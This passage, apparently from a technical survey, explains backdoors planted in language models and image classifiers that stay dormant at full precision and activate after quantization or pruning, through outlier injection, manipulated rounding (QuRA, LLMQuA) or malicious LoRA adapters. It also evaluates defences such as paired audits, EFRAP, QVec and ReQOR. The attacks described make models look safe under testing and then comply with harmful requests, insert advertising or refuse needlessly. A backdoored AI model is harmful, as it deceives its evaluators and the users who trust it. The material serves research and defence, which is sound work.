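A user can't easily repeat this repair, because finding the right weights requires the scores from before the attack. When the researchers instead restored the 5% with the lowest scores in the attacked model, compliance was still 35.7%, 71.0% and 75.3% respectively. Training the suppressor had raised its weights' scores, so many of them were no longer at the very bottom of the ranking.

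Further processing after pruning did not reliably stop the attack. Fine-tuning a pruned Qwen model on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but did not stop the harmful answers. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the training data reduced compliance almost to zero within five training steps. Quantizing the pruned model made little difference, leaving attack success rates at 85% to 128% of their previous values.

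### How an outlier erases its neighbours

In the attack described in *Widening the Gap*, by Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), the attacker trains one module to suppress harmful behaviour that the rest of the model has learned, then plants a few very large weights, or outliers, in that module. The outliers make the quantizer round the weights around them to zero, which disables the suppression.

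Suppose a quantizer stores weights as whole numbers from −7 to 7, and a block contains the weights 0.02, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 7, which is 0.01. The quantizer stores 2, −3, 5 and 7, and the running model recovers the original weights exactly.

Now the attacker adds a weight of 1.4 to the block. The scale rises to 1.4/7 = 0.2, and the same four weights divided by the scale are 0.1, −0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, which all round to zero. The outlier is stored as 7 and restored as 1.4. If the four weights were part of the suppressor, quantization removes their effect.

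This quantizer rounds a weight to zero when it is smaller than half the scale, which is one fourteenth of the largest weight. An outlier just over 0.98 would therefore have been enough to erase the block. An 8-bit quantizer with values from −127 to 127 would require a much larger outlier, more than 254 times as large as its neighbours, or above 17.78 in this case.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the quantizer treats each weight, because small changes to the weights don't affect the result. For any of the four weights to survive quantization, GPTQ would have to adjust it by 0.03 to 0.08, at least three times the block's old scale. For the same reason, adding a little random noise to the weights does little against this attack, though it can defeat interval-based ones.

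The outlier is also present in the full-precision model, where a weight 20 times as large as its neighbours could outweigh their effect on the output. The attacker must therefore ensure that the suppressor works with the outlier in place, for example by putting the outlier where it multiplies inputs that are usually close to zero.

### Results by quantizer

*Widening the Gap* reports high success rates for three kinds of attack against AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants (a family of GGUF types separate from the k-quants). It says earlier attacks consistently failed against these methods, which is slightly too strong, since Egashira and colleagues had already partly succeeded against GPTQ in 2025.

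Seo and colleagues used the official code to repeat the outlier attack on three models under simpler quantizers. They placed the outliers in one feed-forward block, a part of a layer that processes each token separately. Before quantization, none of the attacked models showed the harmful behaviour on any of the 150 test prompts.

| Behaviour | Model | 8-bit | NF4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's mentions | Qwen2.5-3B | 96.0% | 74.7% | 0% |
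| Needless refusals | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 66.0% | 75.3% |

The complete failure with FP4 is striking because the same model mentioned McDonald's in most answers under NF4, which also uses 4 bits. Seo and colleagues do not explain the failure and exclude it from their averages. The 8-bit results show that extra precision does not protect a model if the outliers are large enough. The rates for harmful requests count only answers that gave real help with the request, so they are not directly comparable with Song and colleagues' higher figures, which came from a looser test.

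On these quantizers, contrastive training is more effective on average than outlier injection. Averaged over all three, including the failure, outlier injection put McDonald's into 56.9% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, compared with 76.4% for contrastive training and 22.0% for the original 2024 method in the same study. For needless refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, the averages were 54.0%, 95.1% and 12.7%, respectively. The main advantage of outlier injection is that it also works on quantizers whose rounding an attacker can't predict precisely.

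### What might give the attacks away

Before compression, models altered by either attack pass a test for the harmful behaviour itself, and some look safer than the originals. A clean Mistral-7B complied with 43.7% of harmful requests. The version altered by the pruning attack complied with 6.7% before pruning and 96.3% after pruning with Wanda at 20% sparsity.

Capability tests are more revealing, at least for a user who has the original model's scores. Egashira and colleagues found no significant loss in average benchmark scores before pruning, but an average can hide a large change in one skill. The Qwen2.5-7B model prepared to comply with harmful requests scored 68.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, down from 80.1%. Seo and colleagues found similar losses with the outlier attack. A clean Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the attacked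 version scored 60.8% before quantization. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 62.3% and 59.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause losses of this size, so such losses justify a closer look but don't prove an attack.

Comparing only the attacked model's scores before and after quantization would reveal much less, because disabling the suppressor barely affected general ability. With 8-bit quantization, MMLU scores fell by at most half a point in all three models.

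The weights may contain better evidence. The pruning attack changes weights in the top half of the Wanda ranking and the bottom 1% to 5%, and freezes the rest. Someone with the public base model could subtract its weights from the attacked model's and find that nearly half had not changed, in a pattern that follows their Wanda scores. Egashira and colleagues made a similar comparison and saw the suppressor's scores rise, but they used it to check the attacker's predictions rather than to detect attacks. An attacker could obscure the pattern by slightly changing the frozen weights. The comparison is impossible if the attacker trained the base model and never released a clean version.

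A large outlier is easy to find but hard to interpret, because ordinary language models also contain outliers. *ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a key challenge for quantization. The number and position of the outliers may be more informative. Under NF4, erasing a table of a million weights would take about 15,600 outliers, one in each block of 64, and almost every other weight in the table would be zero after quantization. A user could look for both the outliers and the zeros without a clean copy of the model, but an attacker who needs to disable only part of a module could leave fewer of each.

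## Attackers who control only the quantization tool or an adapter

The attacks on language models described so far require the attacker to alter the checkpoint. Users can avoid them by getting the base model from a trusted publisher, but a quantization tool or adapter from someone else can still introduce a backdoor without changing the published checkpoint.

### Rounding as a free choice

A quantizer doesn't have to round each weight to the nearest stored value. Once it has fixed the scale s, it can store

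⌊w/s⌋ + r

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and r is either 0 or 1. With the earlier weight of 0.137 and scale of 0.02, the result is 6 if r is 0 and 7 if r is 1. With a million weights there are 2 to the power of a million possible roundings, and rounding to nearest is only one of them.

Rounding to nearest minimises the error in each weight separately, but the errors interact. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, give an example with two weights in which quantization raises the model's loss in proportion to

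a² + b² + ab

where a and b are the two rounding errors. Suppose both weights lie 0.6 of a step above the lower stored value. Rounding both to the nearest value, which is up, gives two errors of 0.4 and a total of 0.48. Rounding one up and the other down gives errors of 0.4 and −0.6, and the total is only 0.28.

Nagel and colleagues then quantized the first layer of a ResNet18 image classifier to 4 bits in 100 random ways. Rounding to nearest gave 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Forty-eight of the random roundings did better, and the best reached 63.1%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

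Their method, AdaRound, looks for a good rounding one layer at a time. It minimises

‖Wx − Ŵx‖²

where W contains the layer's original weights, Ŵ the rounded ones and x the layer's inputs for some sample images. There are too many combinations to try them all, so AdaRound lets each r take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts it by gradient descent and gradually pushes it towards 0 or 1. With every layer at 4 bits, rounding to nearest left ResNet18 with 24.0% accuracy, while AdaRound achieved 68.6%, close to the full-precision 69.7%. It needed 1,024 unlabelled images and ten minutes on one graphics card.

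A legitimate quantization tool may therefore round many weights to values other than the nearest, so finding such weights doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

### How QuRA plants a trigger

QuRA, a 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues, inserts a backdoor through rounding alone, without retraining the model. The malicious code runs inside the quantization tool, where it can compute gradients and alter copies of the user's sample data.

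The code first designs the trigger by pasting a small square onto copies of the sample images and adjusting the square's pixels until the full-precision model's outputs shift towards the attacker's class. The rounding then has to shift the outputs less for the attack to work. With a 4-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, a 6-by-6 square gave an attack success rate of 87.8%, compared with 3.3% without this step.

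The code then quantizes the model layer by layer and works out, for each weight, which direction of change would help each of two objectives. The backdoor objective is to make the model give images with the trigger the attacker's label. If the gradient of the backdoor loss is positive, increasing the weight would weaken the backdoor, so the weight should go down, and if the gradient is negative, it should go up. The code also finds a direction for the clean objective, which is to keep the model accurate on ordinary images.

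Where the two directions agree, the code fixes the rounding immediately. Where they conflict, helping the backdoor costs accuracy, so the code does it only for the weights with the highest ratio of

effect on the backdoor / effect on clean accuracy

A weight with effects of 0.8 and 0.1 has a ratio of 8, so it ranks above one with effects of 0.9 and 0.9, although the second would help the backdoor slightly more. In 4-bit image classifiers, the code rounds the top 3% of the conflicting weights to favour the backdoor, then rounds the rest much as AdaRound would to make up for the damage. In the last layer, it also optimises the rounding directly for the attacker's label.

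Both objectives are necessary. When Chen and colleagues ignored the clean objective, attack success on the same ResNet-18 rose to 93.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 30.7%. When they ignored the backdoor objective, attack success was only 7.8%. With both objectives, sacrificing 4% of the conflicting weights instead of 3% raised attack success to 97.0% with little loss of clean accuracy. Sacrificing a much larger share weakened the attack because it left too few weights free to adjust.

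### QuRA's results

The table shows some of the results for three image classifiers and BERT, a small language model that Chen and colleagues trained to classify text. ViT is an image classifier that uses the transformer design, as language models do. Each cell gives clean accuracy after standard quantization, clean accuracy after QuRA, and QuRA's attack success rate.

| Model and dataset | 4 bits | 8 bits |
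|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% / 91.4% / 87.8% | 92.1% / 88.9% / 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% / 53.4% / 78.5% | 53.4% / 20.5% / 95.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% / 63.2% / 100% | 65.4% / 65.0% / 83.6% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% / 97.3% / 99.99% | 97.5% / 97.2% / 99.2% |
| BERT, film review sentences | 85.3% / 84.9% / 100% | 85.9% / 85.1% / 99.2% |
| BERT, full film reviews | 90.8% / 90.8% / 85.2% | 90.3% / 63.3% / 70.6% |

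At 4 bits, the attack usually succeeds with little loss of accuracy. At 8 bits, the stored values are much closer together, so rounding up instead of down changes each weight less. On ResNet-18, the attack then either fails or lowers accuracy so much that an ordinary test would reveal the problem. ViT remains vulnerable, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to its having more weights per layer.

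An optimised trigger can make a model misclassify images even without a backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, the trigger made the original ViT assign 30.9% of images to the attacker's class. Chen and colleagues measured this baseline at full precision but not after quantization without the attack, so some of the attack's success could come from the trigger and ordinary rounding errors. These effects can't explain the result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where fixing the rounding of randomly chosen weights gave an attack success rate of only 2.1%.

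The attack's success also depends on how much sample data the user provides. With 64 images instead of the usual 512, attack success on that ResNet-18 fell from 87.8% to 21.9%. With 2,048 images it was 82.5%, slightly below its peak, probably because the extra clean images strengthened the clean objective.

The attack also worked on three published ImageNet classifiers from Qualcomm, with success rates of at least 99.8%. All three were more accurate after QuRA than after standard quantization. ResNet-18, for instance, scored 64.0% instead of 56.7%. The gain probably comes from the optimised rounding of the other weights. A user who compared two quantization services by accuracy might therefore choose the malicious one.

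Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct triggers, flagged seven of nine backdoored image classifiers. Chen and colleagues then changed how the malicious code prepares its data. One version added correctly labeled images with slightly altered triggers, which made the real trigger harder to reconstruct. Another planted weaker backdoors for other classes, so the attacker's class stood out less. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models made with either version.

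### Why language models need a different method

QuRA depends on gradients and on sample data that resembles the model's task. In *LLMQuA*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why it doesn't carry over directly to large language models. The sample text is usually a small, general collection, so the attacker has few examples to alter. Quantizers process one layer at a time, which limits the information the malicious code has about the whole model. The usual pipelines also don't compute gradients, so the code can't determine which way to round each weight to create the backdoor.

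LLMQuA replaces gradients with knowledge editing, which changes specific associations in a trained model. The attacker supplies a few pairs of source and target tokens, and the malicious code distorts the quantized weights so that the model treats each source token as if it had the target's meaning. For example, a content filter might treat the name of a banned substance as the name of a harmless one. The code also adjusts the quantization settings within each layer to keep the usual distribution of the layer's outputs.

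In tests of content moderation, LLMQuA lowered accuracy on examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack by up to 67.91%, though the typical drop was smaller. In a second scenario, it made models refuse over 90% of the targeted harmless requests. The average loss of general ability was negligible. These results show that an attacker doesn't need gradients to put a backdoor into a language model while quantizing it.

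LLMQuA may be easier to detect than QuRA by comparing the quantized weights with the original checkpoint. QuRA always rounds a weight to one of the two quantized values on either side of it, as AdaRound does, whereas LLMQuA's direct distortions may move weights further. Some legitimate methods, such as GPTQ, also adjust weights before rounding them, so the user would have to know which method the tool was supposed to apply.

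### An adapter that responds to the rounding error

QHijack-LoRA, the adapter attack by Li and colleagues, does not change the base model or the quantization tool. Once the user quantizes the base model, the adapter starts to cause errors in the decisions the attacker targeted.

A LoRA adapter stores two thin tables of weights, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as a table W in the base model. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 needs about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In the usual arrangement, the software quantizes W and leaves the adapter at full precision. For an input x, the layer then computes

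Q(W)x + BAx = Wx + BAx + (Q(W) − W)x

where Q(W) is the quantized table. The difference Q(W) − W is the quantization residual, the rounding error of every weight in the table. The attacker can't change it, but anyone can calculate it for a public base model and a known quantizer.

Within this one layer, the adapter adds BAx whether or not the base is quantized. Its effect can depend on quantization only because the residual slightly changes the numbers that reach later steps. Suppose a base weight of 0.137 is multiplied by an input of 10. The product is 1.37 at full precision, or 1.40 if quantization rounds the weight to 0.14. If the adapter subtracts 1.385 and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is 0 at full precision and 0.015 after quantization. A later layer that multiplies the result by 100 gives 0 or 1.5, which could be enough to change a decision. In a real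 model, training has to find many small differences that it can amplify in this way.

The training objective has the same four parts as the one for dormant backdoors in image classifiers. Instead of images with a trigger, it uses target inputs, the kind that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Li and colleagues minimise

Σ w_q T_q + average(C_q) + 1.4T + C

where T_q and C_q are the losses on target and ordinary inputs under quantizer q, w_q is that quantizer's importance, and T and C are the corresponding full-precision losses. The training doesn't need a straight-through estimator, because the attacker computes each residual once and adds it to the frozen base as a fixed set of numbers.

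The term T keeps the backdoor dormant. Without it, an adapter for financial text gave the attacker's answer on 99.7% of target inputs at full precision, compared with 1.3% for the complete method.

### Training for an unknown quantizer

To prepare for an unknown quantizer, Li and colleagues trained each adapter on five 4-bit quantization methods at once: NF4, FP4, AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding to nearest with one scale per group of weights. During training, they increased the importance w_q of any method q on which the attack was failing.

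They also varied the residuals. In half the updates for AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding, they replaced the exact residual with one of the same size but a somewhat different direction:

new residual = ‖R‖(cu + √(1 − c²)v)

R is the real residual, u is its direction, v is a random direction at right angles to u, and c is a number between 0 and 1. If c is 0.8, the new residual is 0.8 parts old direction and 0.6 parts new, and its size stays the same because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This discourages the adapter from relying on one exact pattern of rounding errors.

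The experiments covered three tasks, each starting from a published adapter. In moderation, with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack relabelled unsafe requests of a chosen kind as safe. In finance, with Mistral-7B, it relabelled negative text as neutral. In function calling, with Qwen3-4B, it replaced one tool's name with another's. The table gives attack success rates. The last column covers nine settings the attacker had not trained on. These used different group sizes for plain rounding and different sample text for AWQ and GPTQ.

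| Task | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | Plain rounding | AWQ | GPTQ | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 7.3% | 70.7% | 91.7% | 72.7% | 94.0% | 47.7% | 24.7–94.3% |
| Finance | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 39.0–99.7% |
| Function calling | 0% | 96.8% | 88.0% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 32.8–96.0% |

The original adapters gave the attacker's answer on at most 10% of target inputs under any of the five methods, so ordinary quantization errors don't explain these results. Under plain rounding, however, the attacked function-calling adapter also chose the attacker's tool for 14% of ordinary requests, which a user might notice.

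Changing only the sample text for GPTQ reduced the attack's success rate in function calling from 96.8% to as little as 32.8%. AWQ's residuals changed least between settings, and the attack remained strong with AWQ. In finance, varying the residuals during training raised the average success rate on the unseen settings from 43.2% to 74.8%.

The adapters also worked with some quantizers they weren't trained on. In six tests with three other 4-bit toolkits, including GGUF's Q4_K_M, success ranged from 40.3% to 77.8%. Under LLM.int8(), it was only 12% to 16%, probably because 8-bit rounding leaves a much smaller residual to amplify. An attacker who prepares for 4-bit methods therefore doesn't need to know the victim's exact settings, but can't count on success with all of them.

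Some users merge an adapter into the base model before quantizing the result, which changes the rounding errors. Merging lowered the attack's average success rate across the five methods to between 43% and 63%, depending on the task. With the function-calling adapter, the attack after merging succeeded only 1.6% of the time under AWQ but 98.4% of the time under plain rounding.

### What the victim can check

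A user who suspects the quantization tool can compare its output with the trusted checkpoint. If the tool was supposed to round every weight to the nearest value, this comparison would reveal an error such as storing 0.137 as 6 instead of 7 at a scale of 0.02. But 6 could be legitimate if the tool was supposed to use AdaRound, which doesn't always round to the nearest value. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for unusually large or suspiciously patterned differences from the original weights, but they didn't test how well this works against QuRA.

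Repeating the quantization with a trusted copy of the tool is a stronger check. Patodiya's rebuilt Ollama files matched the published weights exactly, so an exact match is possible for at least some methods when the recipe is known. Methods that optimise the rounding are harder to reproduce. AdaRound's accuracy varied slightly between runs with different random seeds, so two runs of an untampered tool can produce different files. The user would need the same sample data, settings and seed, which is one reason for signed and reproducible conversion.

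| Attacker controls | Trusted original to compare with | Would an honest repeat of the quantization expose the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization tool | Yes, the checkpoint | Yes, if the method is reproducible |
| Adapter | For the base model, but usually not for the adapter | No, because the quantized base is correct |
| Whole checkpoint | No | No, because an honest tool activates the backdoor |

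A malicious adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so the base still matches its publisher's release and its weights are quantized correctly. Inspecting the adapter's own weights reveals little. In the moderation task, the malicious adapter's overall size was 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the published adapter it was made from. A user who had the published version could compare the two, but an attacker can start from an adapter that nobody else has seen. The user then has to compare the adapter's decisions on the full-precision and quantized bases, as in the paired audit that Li and colleagues propose.

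## Testing and repairing quantized models

The simplest defence against a quantization-activated backdoor is to test the quantized model that will be deployed. Dardini and colleagues list four conditions for their translation attack to succeed: security tests use the full-precision model, users quantize the model afterwards, the malicious output looks like an ordinary weakness of the model, and standard quality scores stay acceptable. Testing the deployed model removes the first two conditions but not the others. A tester who sees "ally" where the text should read "enemy" may still take it for an ordinary mistranslation.

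### When a test of the deployed model is enough

Such a test works well if the malicious behaviour needs no secret trigger, because ordinary requests then reveal it. In the 2024 experiments, an attacked Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 43.4% of its answers under LLM.int8(). If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no mention in ten of them is 0.566¹⁰, or about 0.3%. Rarer behaviour requires reading more answers. If it appears in 1% of them, a tester who reads 300 still has a 5% chance of missing it. The tester must also recognise the behaviour, which is easy for an advertisement but takes an analyser or an expert for insecure code.

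If the backdoor also needs a trigger, quantization only turns a dormant backdoor into an ordinary one, and the tester still has to find the trigger. A two-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 2.5 billion phrases. Neural Cleanse and similar detectors are hard to run on quantized models.

### One checkpoint, many deployed versions

A publisher who wanted to run these tests for every user would have to test many quantized versions. Hugging Face's GGUF repositories hold about ten files each on average, and other users choose NF4, AWQ or GPTQ with their own settings. For their adapter experiments, Li and colleagues prepared 14 different 4-bit versions of each base model from only five methods. Running a 1,000-prompt test on 14 versions would take 14,000 prompts, and the publisher would have to repeat it for every new release. The person who deploys the model has less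 to test, since they know which version they will run.

The cross-precision paired audit, which Li and colleagues proposed in November 2026, is a test for that person. It suits models that make decisions with known right answers, such as content filters. The user collects labelled test inputs, sorts them into groups, and runs each input through the same adapter twice, once on the full-precision base and once on the quantized base. For each group, the user then computes

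H = inputs that were right at full precision but wrong after quantization / all inputs in the group

and rejects the model if H exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group.

Suppose a content filter correctly blocks 55 of 60 unsafe requests at full precision. After quantization, it lets 15 of those 55 through but blocks 3 that it had missed before. H is 15/60, or 25%. The 3 corrections don't lower H, so they can't hide the new errors.

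With 60 inputs per group, the audit rejected the malicious adapters in 100% of trials for 14 of the 15 combinations of task and quantizer, and in 99% for the last. It wrongly rejected the original adapters in 4% of trials for one combination, 1% for another and none for the rest. The tolerance was 12.5% for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks, which is low enough to catch attacks that change nearly every decision in a group. A narrower attack could pass the audit. If only 5 of the 60 unsafe requests concern the attacker's chosen subject, H is at most about 8%, below either tolerance, even when the attack always works. The user also has to repeat the audit after changing the quantizer or settings.

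A user who rejects an adapter can try to repair it. Fine-tuning on the quantized base with up to 256 trusted examples reduced average attack success to between 0% and 5.9%, depending on the task. Halving the adapter's effect worked almost as well for function calling, but in the financial task it left attack success at 29.7% and lowered the task's accuracy measure by 22 points. Removing the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights left attack success between 68% and 99%.

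### Adding noise before quantization

Other repairs try to disable any backdoor in the model without first checking whether it was attacked. The oldest adds a small random number to every weight before quantization. Clipping can leave a weight exactly at the edge of its rounding interval, where about half of all random changes will push it into the next interval. If enough weights round differently as a result, the rounding errors no longer combine as the attacker planned.

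The difficulty is choosing how much noise to add. Seo and colleagues tried three amounts on four language models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights, each altered by the 2024 attack, Q-Misalign or contrastive training. They averaged the results over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. With a noise standard deviation of 0.0001, some models still complied with up to 47.6% of harmful requests. Raising it to 0.001 reduced attack success to at most 10.9%. At 0.01, the smallest model scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve on its four-choice questions. A user can recognize too much noise by the loss of accuracy, but can recognize too little only by testing for the attack itself.

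### Two repairs for image classifiers

Random noise changes many weights that have nothing to do with the backdoor. EFRAP, the 2024 method in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, is more selective. Its designers reasoned that an attacker can make the most use of the weights that rounding changes most. In a classifier with the backdoor of Ma and colleagues, they reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors, rounding down those that would have gone up and vice versa. Attack success fell to nearly zero, but at 4 bits, accuracy on clean inputs sometimes fell badly too.

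Weights with large rounding errors also gain the least error when rounded in the opposite direction. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.149 normally rounds to 0.14, an error of 0.009, and rounding it up to 0.16 raises the error only to 0.011. For a weight of 0.141, rounding up to 0.16 would raise the error from 0.001 to 0.019.

EFRAP looks for a compromise by minimising

Σ eᵢ · d(rᵢ, 1 − nᵢ) + ‖Wx − Ŵx‖²

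where eᵢ is the error from rounding weight i to the nearest value, nᵢ is the direction of that rounding (1 for up, 0 for down), rᵢ is the direction EFRAP chooses, and d is a penalty that shrinks as rᵢ approaches the opposite of nᵢ. EFRAP takes the second part, and its way of searching for a good rounding, from AdaRound. The second part is essential. In a 4-bit classifier with 81.3% clean accuracy and 96.7% attack success, the first part alone reduced attack success to 5.7% but accuracy to 51.5%. The full method gave 85.2% accuracy and 2.3% attack success.

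EFRAP reduced attack success from at least 96% to at most 4.3% across three attacks, two datasets and two bit-widths. It needed 1% of the training images, without labels, and took about seven minutes for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose in all twelve cases. EFRAP's designers suggest that removing the backdoor frees capacity for the main task, but optimised rounding also raises accuracy in models without a backdoor, so the gain may have little to do with the backdoor.

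Activation correction, from an overlapping team, is applied after quantization, so it can be used with any quantizer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, compared each neuron's output before and after quantization. Quantization noticeably shifted the outputs of neurons important to the backdoor but barely changed those of other neurons. The shift was largest on images with the trigger but also appeared on clean ones, so a defender can find it without knowing the trigger. The method goes through the layers in order, adjusting the quantized model's weights until each layer's outputs match those of the full-precision model.

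An optional step makes clean images behave a little more like images with the trigger. Many classifiers store the average and spread of each layer's values during training, and these figures partly reflect the trigger because the attacker's training set included it. The defender nudges the layer's inputs towards the stored figures before making the correction. This mostly makes the repair more consistent. In one test, the step reduced attack success from 2.2% to 1.6% and its standard deviation from 1.8 to 0.2 points. In the same twelve cases used to test EFRAP, the complete method left attack success at no more than 2.1%.

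Defences designed for ordinary backdoors did much worse when applied before quantization. Fine-tuning on 5% of CIFAR-10's training data cut the success rate of Tian and colleagues' attack to 1.7% at 8 bits, but Ma and colleagues' attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that such a model already fits clean images so well that further training hardly changes the relevant weights.

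### Changing how a language model rounds

The first of three related repairs for language models, all from 2026, is QVec. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, treat the rounding error as a direction that leads from good behaviour to bad, and step the other way before quantizing:

new W = W − α(Q(W) − W)

where Q(W) is the quantized model and α sets the size of the step. In the earlier toy model, rounding to the nearest 0.1 raised each of the weights 0.26, −0.14 and −0.14 by 0.04 and made the model comply. With α = 0.3, the new weights are 0.248, −0.152 and −0.152. They round to 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and the model refuses. With α = 0.1, the weights stay inside their old intervals and nothing changes.

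If the stored values are evenly spaced and the scale is fixed, setting α = 0.3 reverses the rounding of every weight whose error exceeds about 0.38 of a step, which is 23% of the weights if errors are spread evenly. QVec is therefore close to EFRAP's first experiment. It has no term to protect the layer's output, so some loss of ability is to be expected.

Yang and colleagues say that QVec needs no trigger samples. Their procedure first discards any value of α that reduces accuracy too much. If attack samples are available, it then picks the remaining value with the lowest attack success. Without them, the user can tell which values preserve enough accuracy but not which ones weaken the backdoor.

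FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors, and its users also tune it by measuring attack success, according to Seo and colleagues. QuantGuard, from the same researchers as FlipGuard, is closer to the complete EFRAP. In *Breaking the Rounding Trap*, Zheng, Du and colleagues (2026) use gradient descent to adjust the full-precision weights so that an unmodified quantizer rounds the high-error ones the other way. Two other loss terms keep the model's output probabilities and weights close to the originals. The method needs a small set of ordinary text but no examples of the attack. It takes more computation than QVec's single subtraction.

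### How ReQOR compares the two versions

ReQOR, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction to each layer's output. Finding the correction requires isolating the effect of quantization on that layer alone. Simply comparing the layer's outputs in the original and quantized models would mix in errors from earlier layers.

Suppose a layer has a single weight, 0.137 at full precision and 0.14 after quantization. Because of errors in earlier layers, the layer receives 10 in the full-precision model and 11 in the quantized one. The outputs are 1.37 and 1.54, a difference of −0.17. If both versions receive 11, the outputs are 1.507 and 1.54, so the layer itself contributes −0.033 of the difference. The other −0.137 comes from the earlier layers.

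ReQOR runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, lets it generate up to 16 tokens for each, and records the inputs that reach every layer. It feeds each input to both versions of the layer and collects the differences. Each difference is a list of numbers, one for each of the layer's outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, then finds the directions in which the differences are largest. The repaired layer computes

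output = f_Q(x) + P(f_F(x) − f_Q(x))

where f_F and f_Q are the full-precision and quantized versions and P keeps only the chosen directions. If a layer has two outputs, the difference for some input is (0.30, 0.10), and the main direction moves both outputs equally, the repair adds (0.20, 0.20) and leaves the rest uncorrected. The difference depends on the input in a simple linear way, so ReQOR can store the whole correction as a small adapter and the user doesn't have to keep the full-precision model in memory.

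The repair's success depends heavily on which directions are restored. On a Qwen2.5-3B model with the contrastive advertising attack, restoring the 32 main directions in each layer reduced McDonald's mentions from 76.4% to zero. Restoring 32 random directions left them at 64.3%, and restoring the 32 weakest left them at 75.1%. Taking the inputs from the quantized model also helps. In nine tests that restored a single direction per layer, no attack survived when the inputs came from text generated by the quantized model, but five partly survived when the inputs came from the full-precision model's text.

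Good error correction can disable a backdoor even if it was not designed as a defence. Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with the same inputs, ReQOR makes the same correction as QERA, an existing method for recovering accuracy lost in quantization. In one test on an attacked Gemma model, QERA also reduced harmful compliance to zero when it used the quantized model's own inputs.

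### The defences compared

Seo and colleagues tested the defences on the same attacked models. The middle columns of the table show results for contrastive training attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three quantizers. The MMLU column averages Qwen2.5-3B's scores over all three kinds of attack in the study. The last column gives average attack success for outlier injection across eight combinations of model, behaviour and quantizer.

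| Version | Tuned by testing for the attack? | McDonald's mentions | Needless refusals | Harmful compliance | MMLU | Outlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantization | – | 0% | 3.3% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 0% |
| Quantized, no defence | – | 76.4% | 33.6% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 68.2% |
| Noise (0.001) | Yes | 0% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 60.2% | 58.7% |
| QVec | Yes | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
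| FlipGuard | Yes | 0% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 57.9% | – |
| QuantGuard | No | 0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | No | 0% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 62.4% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | No | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 63.7% | 0.3% |

Against the contrastive attack, noise and QuantGuard do about as well as ReQOR, whose advantage is mainly in its MMLU score. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, needless refusals stayed at 11.3% with the full version of ReQOR but fell to 1.3% with QuantGuard. The comparison may also understate how well QVec and FlipGuard work, because Seo and colleagues used one fixed setting for each instead of tuning it to the model. They reasoned that a real user wouldn't know which attack to tune against.

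The methods differ much more clearly against outlier injection. In the earlier example, an outlier raised the scale to 0.2 and made the quantizer round weights of 0.02 to 0.07 to zero. Reversing the rounding would store them as 0.2, which is 3 to 10 times too large. Neither value restores the suppressor, so defences that only change rounding help little. ReQOR instead adds back the missing part of the layer's output, whatever the stored values are.

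The version with all directions is less practical than its results suggest. It raised memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB on average over the four models. The original models took up 9.74 GiB at 32 bits, so 16-bit copies would need about 4.87 GiB. A user with enough memory for this version could run the 16-bit model instead and avoid quantization. With 32 directions, memory use was 2.90 GiB, about 3% more than without a defence.

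### Is the full-precision model a safe reference?

All these repairs, apart from plain noise, use the full-precision model as a guide to good behaviour. This is reasonable because the attacker tries to make the model behave well before quantization, but the attacker doesn't always succeed. Seo and colleagues had to leave out one attacked Gemma model because it already complied with 66.7% of harmful requests at full precision, and a perfect repair would have reproduced that behaviour.

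An attacker could also plant an ordinary backdoor alongside the dormant one. The full-precision and quantized models would then misbehave alike when the trigger is present. The paired audit would record no new error, and activation correction or ReQOR would treat the bad output as correct. Yang and colleagues state that QVec offers no guarantee against backdoors that are active at full precision. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) proposes a method for image classifiers meant to handle both ordinary backdoors and those activated by quantization or pruning. Without such a method, a user needs separate tests for the two kinds.

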